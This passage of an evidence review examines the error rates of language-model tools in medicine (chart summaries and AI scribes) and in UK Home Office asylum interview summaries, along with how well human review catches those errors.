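The state's medical boards can act against physicians who break the law, and Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) reports that they expected to set up a complaints process. But a patient who saw no notice would have little reason to complain. The hospital has better evidence of whether a clinician read the draft, because its logs record when the clinician opened the message and when the reply was sent. If a 160-word draft was sent unedited after three seconds, nobody read it properly. A gap of three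 minutes is weaker evidence that someone did, since the clinician may have been on the phone.

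## Summaries of medical records and notes of consultations

A doctor who doubts a drafted message can check it against the notes and test results in the patient's chart. Language models now write parts of the chart too. Some tools summarise existing notes, so that a doctor meeting a patient for the first time can read a paragraph instead of dozens of pages. Others, known as AI scribes, record a consultation and turn it into a note for the doctor to sign.

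Anyone can check a model's summary of a medical record against the original notes. When an AI scribe writes up a consultation, the clinician can check the note only against their memory and sometimes a recording. People who read the note later usually have nothing to check it against.

### Condensing a chart

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested a summary tool that Epic had built into its record software. In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego tried it on recent patients' records before the hospital put it into use. They left written comments on 147 summaries.

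Praise was the most common kind of comment, with 71 instances. The physicians reported missing information 46 times, confusing information 20 times, and fabricated or wrong information five times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although the tool had processed a note that mentioned it. Another 27 comments concerned the tool's limit of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), which sometimes left room for only two notes. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Current models can take in far more text, which should solve the space problem but not omissions like the one in the transplant case.

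One of the five errors misstated the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. In their discussion, Kahl and colleagues write that the summary had "severe" in place of "moderate", but according to the physician's comment, which they also print, the cardiologist had written "severe" and the summary had "moderate". Overstating the disease could lead to unnecessary treatment, and understating it could delay a valve replacement. Either word fits the sentence, so a reader would have to open the cardiology note to find the mistake.

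The comments cover only what the physicians noticed, so the true number of omissions was probably higher. Some physicians gave a summary a positive rating on the vendor's form and then criticised it in the comments, so a hospital that collected only the ratings would have missed those complaints.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) checked summaries more systematically. They randomly selected 100 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital and had two OpenAI models summarise the doctor's note for each. Two emergency medicine residents then compared every summary with the note, section by section.

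| Share of summaries | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| With no errors | 10% | 33% |
| Contradicting the note | 36% | 10% |
| Containing fabricated information | 64% | 42% |
| Omitting relevant information | 50% | 47% |

GPT-4's summaries contradicted the original notes much less often than the older model's did, but they left out relevant information almost as often. Their shorter length may explain part of this, since they had a median of 235 words and the older model's had 370. The original notes were about 800 words long.

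GPT-4 would have fabricated less often in live use than the 42 percent found here. The hospital had blacked out identifying details for research, and 15 of the 48 fabrications that the reviewers categorised came from GPT-4 filling those gaps. Another 11 described specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. A family doctor who reads that a rheumatologist will see the patient may not make the referral.

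A senior emergency physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7. The average score was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. In one, the diagnosis of migraine had been blacked out, and the summary gave vertigo "likely due to a stroke" instead. Another summary left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol, and a third left out the patient's eye pressure measurement.

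Both models are obsolete, and the *HalluWorld* results suggest that the strongest current ones would fabricate much less when given the note. But any model that cuts 800 words to 235 still has to leave information out, and doctors disagree about what matters. Kahl and colleagues' tool used one prompt for every department, although emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things in a chart.

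### How clinicians' own summaries compare

Doctors also make mistakes when they summarise, so the useful comparison is between a model's summary and what a doctor would have written, or having no summary at all.

For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British GPs wrote 70 realistic but invented patient records, each covering ten consultations. A different GP and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other GPs rated both versions. The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00. Raters found 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's, and judged that GPT-4 left out less of the important information. GPT-4's main weakness was padding, as raters agreed that a summary had nothing superfluous in only 41 percent of ratings for GPT-4,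 compared with 92 percent for the doctors. The raters were not told who wrote each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90 percent of the time, so their opinions of AI could have affected the scores.

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the "one-liner", the sentence an emergency doctor uses to sum up a patient's history and complaint. Emergency physicians compared the model's sentence with the original doctor's for 99 visits. They preferred the model's in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties, but this difference could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy ratings was clearer, with 4.18 out of 5 for the model and 3.40 for the doctors.

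That accuracy gap probably makes the model look better than it should. Raters judged both sentences against the notes GPT-4o had been given, which came from an earlier hospital stay. The original doctor had also met the patient, so any detail in the doctor's sentence that came from the patient that day would have looked unsupported. The researchers removed 12 cases in which the doctor's sentence described a different complaint from the one given to the model, but smaller discrepancies would have remained.

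Other comparisons had mixed results. *Clinical Text Summarization*, a 2023 preprint by Van Veen and colleagues, found that models adapted to the task fabricated information less often than human experts. But in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher than the model's on correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

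All of these tests compare texts, so they don't measure what a doctor learns by writing a summary. The GPs in Shemtob's study took a median of seven minutes to read a record before summarising it. A doctor who has done that reading may notice when the patient contradicts the record, whereas one who has read only GPT-4's summary knows only what it includes. Relying on that summary can therefore leave a doctor less prepared, even if it is as good as one the doctor would have written. But a standard GP appointment in Britain lasts ten minutes, and few doctors can spend seven of them reading. For many patients, the realistic alternative to a model's summary is that the doctor skims the latest entry.

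### How an AI scribe turns a conversation into a note

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes how the scribes usually work. A microphone records the consultation, and speech recognition converts the sound into a transcript with the speakers labelled. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes with information from the existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and it becomes part of the chart.

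Products differ in how long they keep the recording and transcript. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but removes the only source anyone could later check the note against.

Both transcription and drafting can introduce mistakes. Speech recognition often mishears or drops "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question about symptoms. In a test on dictated orthodontic records, one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Cardiologists in the Netherlands, writing in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, found the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. They also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had mentioned having had cancer. Cardiologists do not give that advice,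 but the error is harder to notice than *plantenzorg* because the sentence is ordinary in a medical note.

Even with a correct transcript, the language model has to work out what the speakers meant. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an example from a test by Fox and colleagues, who put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one simulated visit, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

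A scribe also leaves out whatever nobody says aloud. For *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians at the University of California, Davis, 18 of whom had used the hospital's scribe. They complained that notes lacked the patient's past medical history, because doctor and patient seldom discuss it during the visit. The scribe also did not help with the physical examination, since few doctors describe their findings aloud. Some physicians had started reciting the history to the device before seeing the patient.

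### From errors per sentence to errors per note

The most detailed count of scribe errors comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each using 25 transcripts of mock GP consultations. Most experiments tested a different prompt or way of organising the task. GPT-4 wrote most of the notes, but clinicians wrote the notes in one experiment for comparison. Two doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences in the 450 notes against the transcript, and marked anything clinically relevant that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

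| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of fabrications) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A major error was one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that the average note had over three times as many major omissions as major fabrications.

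The two percentages in the table are not directly comparable, because one is a share of note sentences and the other is a share of transcript sentences. A transcript is much longer than a note and includes greetings and small talk that the note doesn't need.

A rate of 1.47 percent sounds low, but a doctor signs whole notes. The notes averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence has the same chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, then

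P(at least one fabrication in a note) = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 0.35

So about one note in three would contain a fabricated sentence, and by the same calculation about one in six would contain a major one. The difference between counting sentences and counting notes also helps explain why published rates vary so widely, from 1.47 to 61.6 percent according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries. Williams and colleagues' 42 percent was a share of whole summaries, and it is much closer to one in three than to 1.47 percent.

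The independence assumption overstates the share of notes that contain a fabrication, because errors tend to cluster in fewer notes. In one experiment, GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note. The 25 notes from that experiment, out of 450 in total, contained 54 of the 191 fabrications. Excluding them lowers the estimate from 35 to about 28 percent, assuming they were of average length. The estimate would fall further if errors also clustered within the other experiments.

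The best prompts did far better than the average. One produced two major fabrications and no major omissions in 25 notes. But with so few notes, the true rate of major omissions could still be as high as about 11 percent, and the team refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to score them. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts. GPT-4 is also out of date, so the calculation is more useful as a method than as an estimate for scribes on sale now.

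The clinicians' notes in the comparison experiment had slightly more fabrications than the model's but fewer omissions. In Shemtob's study, the GPs omitted more than the model, perhaps because they were condensing ten consultations into 100 words. Asgari and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the average human-written note has one error and four omissions. O'Kane and colleagues describe a study of nurses in which half of the patient problems discussed aloud were never written down. A scribe that captures more of the conversation could improve on that even if it sometimes invents a detail.

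### What physicians found in their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers the first two months of the UC Davis scribe, July and August 2024. In those months, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18 percent of these drafts, fabrications in 11.5 percent, and statements from the visit that were wrongly included or attributed in 9.3 percent.

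Most of the errors were mild, but 19 drafts (5.3 percent) contained one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft for a patient with ankle pain included an instruction to start taking aspirin, which was not part of the plan. Another included a diagnosis of diabetes for a patient who did not have it.

The UC Davis fabrication rate is about a third of the one calculated from Asgari's sentences. A newer or better scribe could explain some of the difference, and so could the way the physicians checked. Asgari's doctors compared each sentence with a transcript. The UC Davis physicians checked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and the figures include only the errors they noticed. They had also volunteered for the pilot and knew they were looking for mistakes, which may have made them more careful than usual.

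The software company supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 2 to 69 percent of words changed. If physicians were as likely to leave a dangerous draft unedited as a sound one, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes entered the record unedited with a potentially serious error. The real number could be lower, because a physician who spots a serious error will normally fix it. The total including edited notes could be higher, because a physician can edit one sentence and miss an error in another.

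When clinicians do edit these notes, they seem to focus more on clinical content than on wording. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 visits and found that the most frequent changes concerned orders such as lab tests (40 percent), symptoms (30 percent) and prescriptions (27 percent). Only 7 percent involved language style. With drafted patient messages, by contrast, much of the editing was about tone and local practice. Some of the edits to notes added details that nobody had said aloud, so they were not corrections of the model.

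A physician who didn't understand what a patient said can't check the note against memory. One such physician, interviewed by Ketchersid and colleagues, had used the scribe in visits conducted partly in Pashto and said, "I'm presuming that it's understanding Pashto". An interpreter doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers planted interpreting errors in simulated English and Spanish visits, and the scribes carried errors into the notes. A physician who heard only the interpreter's version would remember the same wrong answer, so the note would look right.

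### What review removed from dictated notes

Hospitals used speech recognition for decades before language models. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) measured errors before and after human review in 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made a careful transcript from the audio and compared all three versions with it.

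| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6 to 7.8 percent as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from transcriptionists, who removed a net 91 percent of the significant errors. Doctors then removed about half of those that remained. Transcriptionists normally work with the audio and have no other task. With an AI scribe, there is usually no transcriptionist, so the doctor, who was the weaker reviewer in this study, checks the draft alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because the errors that reached them were the ones a professional had already missed.

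Many of the old errors were also easy to spot. The software wrote "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 days", and "cereal" for "serial". A language model rarely leaves such nonsense in a note, because it writes sentences that make sense whether or not they are true. Some dictation errors were also harder to spot. One dictated prescription was for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

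Doctors who dictate choose every word themselves, so they know fairly exactly what the text should contain. An AI scribe decides what to include and how to phrase it, so the doctor has to compare an unfamiliar text with a conversation. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying the speech-recognition evidence directly to current scribes, because they interpret the visit as well as transcribing it.

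### Time saved and errors left in signed notes

Most trials of AI scribes have measured time and well-being. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two commercial scribes with usual documentation. O'Kane and colleagues report that only one scribe reduced the time spent writing notes relative to usual care. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both improved physicians' scores on a well-being questionnaire. Both scribes continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

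Larger studies without random assignment have found modest savings:

- Across five American academic health systems, Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with nearly 7,000 who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and saw about one extra patient every two weeks.
- In one emergency department, doctors using a scribe spent about 73 seconds less on each patient's documentation during the shift, a fall of 28 percent, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*.
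- Kaiser Permanente reported saving nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks, as Ekstrom (2026) notes in *Beyond Time Saved*. Shared among more than 7,000 physicians, that is under 14 minutes a week each.

Studies like these count reading the draft as documentation time, so a physician who signs after only a glance will appear to save the most time. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues describe, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

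Few researchers have measured the errors that remain after clinicians sign AI-written notes. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in live use. None systematically compared the content of AI-written and clinician-written notes, and none tested for automation bias. In another live study, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes and judged the scribe safe. Clinicians who miss an error when signing a note may well miss it again in an audit.

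Some errors go uncaught, though the reports described here give no rate. Several physicians at UC Davis described mistakes in colleagues' notes that the signing doctor had not corrected. One had received a note from a family doctor with recommendations that would normally come from a surgeon, and suspected that the scribe had written them. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch found such errors in England. None of the 27 scribes in use there is regulated as a medical device.

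### How an error in a signed note reaches the next summary

Suppose the physician at UC Davis had not noticed that the model's draft wrongly listed diabetes, and had signed it. The error would have become part of the patient's medical record. If an emergency doctor asked a chart tool for a summary of the same patient a year later, the tool would include diabetes because the signed note lists it. A careful doctor who opened the note would find that it supports the summary. By then the recording of the visit might be gone, and the first physician would probably not remember the visit.

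The tests of chart summaries described earlier would also miss this error. Williams and colleagues, like Golchini and colleagues, judged accuracy against the notes that the model received, so a summary that repeated a false diagnosis from those notes would count as accurate.

Omitted information is even harder to recover. If the scribe leaves out a patient's report of weight loss and the doctor does not add it, no later summary of the chart can include it, and a reader who compares the summary with the entire chart will not find the omission.

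Errors also accumulate as a chart grows. If 2 percent of signed notes contained a serious uncaught error, a hypothetical figure, a chart of ten notes would have about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, again assuming independence. The patient may later correct an error, a blood test may reveal it, or another doctor may wonder why someone with diabetes takes no medication for it. But copying makes an error look better supported than it is, because after three visits the same mistake can appear in three signed notes. One UC Davis physician's normal practice was to copy the previous note forward, including the assessment and plan, and edit from there.

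Another UC Davis physician worried about a "telephone effect" in teaching hospitals, where a medical student questions the patient, a scribe writes the note, and a senior doctor signs it. The senior doctor has no memory of the conversation to check the note against, and may assume the student has already checked it.

Scribes may also increase the demand for summaries. In several of the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, notes became longer after clinicians started using a scribe, although the clinicians typed less of them. Kahl and colleagues cite evidence that outpatient notes had already grown 60 percent longer over a decade, and that doctors spend more than five minutes reviewing each chart. Longer notes strengthen the case for having a model condense them, but also make it less likely that anyone will read the originals.

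## Summaries of asylum interviews in the UK Home Office

A person who claims asylum in the United Kingdom explains in an interview why they fled, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, then decides the claim using the transcript and other evidence. Since April 2026, caseworkers have also had a summary of the transcript written by a language model. They can check the summary against the transcript, but that requires the reading the summary was meant to reduce. If they miss something, the Home Office may send the person back to a country where they are in danger.

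### What the two tools do

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in particular countries. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now well out of date. Open Rights Group is a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.

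APS combines retrieval with generated text and gives references. The caseworker must open the full policy note before relying on the answer. But the notes are themselves summaries and slow to update, as Open Rights Group points out, so an answer that accurately reflects them can still be incomplete or out of date.

ACS only summarises interviews. Johari (2026) contrasts a retrieval tool, which shows existing text, with a generative model, which reconstructs a person's testimony in new words. The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence therefore had to search the transcript for its source.

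### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots of both tools. Each pilot ran in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available. Caseworkers with the tool and a comparison group without it logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
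|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

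The 23 minutes saved was a 32 percent reduction in the time spent reviewing the transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. APS saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while staff wrote the decision.

Most ACS users in the survey (77 percent) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23 percent, about six of the 26 respondents, were not fully confident in the summaries. Only six of the 45 caseworkers in the second phase answered the survey, and the Home Office left their answers out.

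To test the effect on decisions, assessors reviewed a sample from both groups and upheld a similar share in each. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse, but cautioned that the pilots were small. They were too small to rule out a substantial effect. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that 51 percent of sampled asylum decisions met the department's quality standard in the year to March 2025. If the pass rate in the ACS pilot was similar, chance alone could have produced a gap of 11 percentage points between the groups, or hidden a real one of that size, even if the assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases. They reviewed only some of them, so chance could have produced or hidden an even larger gap.

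### Specialists checked every pilot summary first

In the pilot, a technical specialist checked each summary for accuracy before a caseworker saw it. Specialists judged 9 percent of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them. Caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way.

The specialist check was a sensible way to protect claimants during the trial, but caseworkers now use the model's summaries without it. The pilot's survey answers and its finding about decision quality therefore apply to summaries that a specialist had already approved. The six doubtful users are more notable because the summaries they saw had been checked.

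Suppose the model writes 1,000 summaries and 90 are faulty. In the pilot, specialists would have removed the faulty summaries they recognised, and caseworkers would have received the other 910 plus any faulty ones the specialists missed. In live use, caseworkers receive all 1,000 and must find the faults themselves. The pilot could not measure how many they would find, because specialists removed the faulty summaries first. If caseworkers missed two thirds of the faulty summaries, as the physicians did with faulty draft messages, they would miss 60 of the 90.

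A caseworker who misses a fault in the summary won't necessarily make a wrong decision, because the fault may be trivial or the caseworker may rely on the transcript for that point. The pilot did not measure how often either happens.

The Home Office could hardly have kept having specialists check every case, because a specialist has to know what is in the transcript to find missing information. If reading it takes the specialist as long as it took the comparison group, the department would spend 72 minutes of specialist time to save 23 minutes of a caseworker's. The time savings in the evaluation are for caseworkers only and do not deduct the time spent on this checking.

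### What specialists found after the rollout

Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, described the rollout in written answers to Parliament. In *Asylum*, Norris (2025) reported that all caseworkers had access to APS and that ACS would follow in the new year. On 20 April 2026, he answered a question about error rates with the pilot's figure of 9 percent and noted that ACS was not yet in operational use. ACS went live on 27 April, and Norris told Parliament that the arrangements for its continuing evaluation were still "being set out".

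Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries by the end of July, according to the department's replies to freedom of information requests, reported in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). Of these, 139 passed, 45 (22 percent) failed, and 19 are unexplained. Specialists gave a second review to 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 failed again.

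If the second verdict is final, 30 of the 203 summaries (15 percent) were faulty. If all 45 initial failures were among the 56, specialists reversed at least 15 of them. People whose task was to look for faults evidently disagreed quite often about what counted as one.

The 95 percent confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is about 17 to 28 percent for 45 failures in 203 summaries and about 11 to 20 percent for 30 failures. These ranges describe the error rate in all the summaries only if specialists chose the 203 at random, and the figures cannot show whether they did. The true rate is probably lower if they picked summaries that caseworkers had complained about, and probably higher if they picked short or simple interviews.

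Specialists applied different tests in the pilot and in live sampling, where Open Rights Group emphasises that the failure rate is above the pilot's 9 percent. In the pilot, they removed a summary if it was inaccurate or was missing information. In live sampling, according to Illingworth, a summary fails only if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for a low relevance score alone.

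A fluent, accurate summary could omit the claimant's account of being tortured and still pass, unless the specialist also judged it useless for understanding the case. Some summaries that passed would probably have failed the pilot's test, and others may have failed because they were unhelpful rather than wrong. The two rates therefore do not show whether the tool became less accurate after the pilot, but even the lower live estimate gives no reason to think that 9 percent was too pessimistic.

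Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's article *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, this percentage is based on an estimated 70,000 cases processed in those months. Illingworth reaches the same estimate by multiplying an average of 17,515 cases a month by four. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote.

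ACS was live for just over three of those months, which would reduce the total to about 55,000 cases and raise the share that specialists checked to about 0.4 percent. Some of those cases may not have involved a new interview to summarise. If there were only 20,000 summaries, specialists checked 1 percent of them.

A random sample of 203 gives almost the same confidence interval for the error rate whether it is drawn from 20,000 summaries or 70,000, so the exact share checked has little effect on the estimate. The share does matter to the people whose claims depended on the summaries, because on any of these totals specialists did not check at least 98 percent of them, and any other checking was up to the caseworker.

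Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox. Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. If the tool wrote 20,000 summaries and 15 percent were faulty, caseworkers could have reported 3,000. As Illingworth notes, voluntary reporting always misses cases, and a busy caseworker may spot an error, ignore the summary and move on. The number of reports therefore doesn't show what share of faulty summaries caseworkers detect, but the Home Office has published no better figure.

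There is less information about APS. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that specialists were continuing to test it. According to EIN, the new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. APS gives references to the policy notes, so a caseworker can check its answers more easily than the summaries in the ACS pilot, which had no references.

### Whether the time saved comes from reading less

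The Home Office's main answer to these concerns is that ACS cannot decide a claim. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes about the claimant before they decide. A caseworker who follows this rule will read the original transcript, which is more than most of the doctors and advisers described earlier had to do. Quality assessors also check samples of interviews and decisions, including whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted.

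The work that caseworkers did without these tools also needed a lot of improvement. In August and September 2025 a Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and judged that 37 contained too little evidence to support a decision. A good summary could help an inexperienced caseworker see which parts of an account need more attention.

The rule requires caseworkers to read the evidence, but *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, points out that they have no duty to check the tool's output against its source. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript will notice many errors anyway, so the summary's effect depends on whether caseworkers do read it. The reported saving of 23 minutes is a reason to doubt that they do, because the time was saved on reviewing the transcript, the task the rule requires.

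Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record. That is probably right, but it matters whether the caseworker has already heard the claimant's account. In the inspector's 2025 survey, 73 percent of 252 caseworkers always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview also decides the claim. For them the summary may replace a second reading, and some pilot users described it as a refresher. A caseworker who takes over someone else's interview did not hear the account, so skimming the transcript would leave them dependent on the summary.

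The average times fit either habit. For a 50-page transcript, 49 minutes allows just under a minute a page, which is enough for one quick reading but leaves little time to check the summary against the transcript. The pilot summaries had no page references, so they could not have saved much time by helping caseworkers find passages. Some users reported saving little time for this reason.

Conditions in the decision-making units make skimming more likely. Tuckett found that managers had raised productivity targets in July 2025 although no core unit was meeting its quality target. In the survey, 84 percent of caseworkers thought senior managers prioritised quantity of work, and 2 percent thought they prioritised quality. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42 percent, typically after about 11 months. With that turnover, some claims must pass to people who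 were not at the interview.

The pilot tested for over-reliance by asking users about it. Only 11 people took part in the ACS interviews, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. People affected by automation bias are often unaware of it, so their answers are weak evidence either way. The assessors' question about whether a caseworker considered every document has a similar weakness, because a decision letter can mention a transcript that its writer only skimmed.

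The Home Office could test this without risk to claimants by giving caseworkers closed cases whose summaries contain known errors and checking which errors affected their decisions. It could also compare how much of the transcript caseworkers opened with and without a summary. If those who read every page saved no time, the department would have to choose between keeping the 23-minute saving and keeping the rule.

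So far, the time saved has not led to more decisions. According to EIN, Open Rights Group found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 percent. This doesn't establish that the tools slowed the work, because the backlog had already fallen below 50,000 cases by November 2025, and staff numbers or the mix of claims may also have changed.

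### The legal opinion and the claimant as a possible reviewer

Claimants are best able to spot an omission because they know what they told the interviewer. They can correct the interview record, but the Home Office does not show them the summary. According to Illingworth, Turley wrote in August 2026 that claimants are "not specifically told" about the use of AI in considering their claims.

In March 2026 three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, concluded that this was likely to be unlawful. They wrote Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the group commissioned. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out their main arguments:

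- Procedural fairness gives claimants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and how, and to receive the summary.
- A caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook evidence that the law requires them to consider, or base a decision on a serious error of fact.
- The department has a duty to make reasonable inquiries before it acts, known as the *Tameside* duty. It may breach this if it does not properly investigate the tools' accuracy, possible bias and effect on decisions, and whether it could save the time without AI.
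- Summaries of interviews contain sensitive personal data, such as a claimant's religion or sexual orientation, so data protection law requires them to be accurate.

The opinion is advice to a campaign group and does not bind the Home Office or a court. Its argument about overlooked evidence also depends on whether caseworkers read the transcript. If they all do, as the Home Office requires, a faulty summary is much less likely to make a decision unlawful. The argument for telling claimants depends less on this, because the barristers base it on the seriousness of the decision and the claimant's ability to correct the record.

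The barristers also criticise the department for not publishing an equality impact assessment, without which it cannot show that it has met its equality duties. The Home Office states in its evaluation that it completed assessments for both tools and that they show compliance, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing them. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test this for every group.

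Claimants have the knowledge to check the summary and a strong reason to do so, so showing it to them would add a useful review. Many would need a translation and some would need a lawyer's help, which would add to the cost. Some would dispute accurate summaries or try to add evidence that they had not given in the interview. A caseworker could settle most disputes about what the claimant had said by checking the transcript, and page references would make that much quicker.

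Without access to the summary, a claimant's main chance to find an error comes after a refusal. If the refusal letter repeats a false statement from the summary, the claimant or a lawyer can check it against the interview record. If the summary left out a threat and the caseworker never considered it, the claimant or lawyer has to notice that the letter does not mention the threat. They may still not suspect the summary, because nobody has told them it exists.

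Errors corrected on appeal may not lead to improvements in the tool. Tuckett found that the Home Office had been unable to give decision-making units data on appeal outcomes since it moved to a new case-management system. The department expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

### What the borders inspector has examined

Tuckett's inspection ran from June to December 2025, before the ACS rollout, and examined the quality of asylum decisions in general. Only six of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had used ACS, while 95 had used APS. Inspectors said the use of AI in asylum casework was in its infancy, and found that the effectiveness and reliability of APS varied.

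Inspectors also found that staff had used Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers told inspectors that they had dealt with these cases. In the survey, 38 caseworkers (15 percent) reported using AI tools other than ACS and APS, though some may have been referring to permitted uses. Withdrawing the official tools would not necessarily end the use of AI summaries, and the department would have no sampling results for any tools staff used instead.

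The inspector's three recommendations concern the department's culture, the priority it gives to quality, and how it learns from mistakes. None is specifically about AI. The Home Office accepted all three, according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published, covering asylum casework, administrative reviews*.

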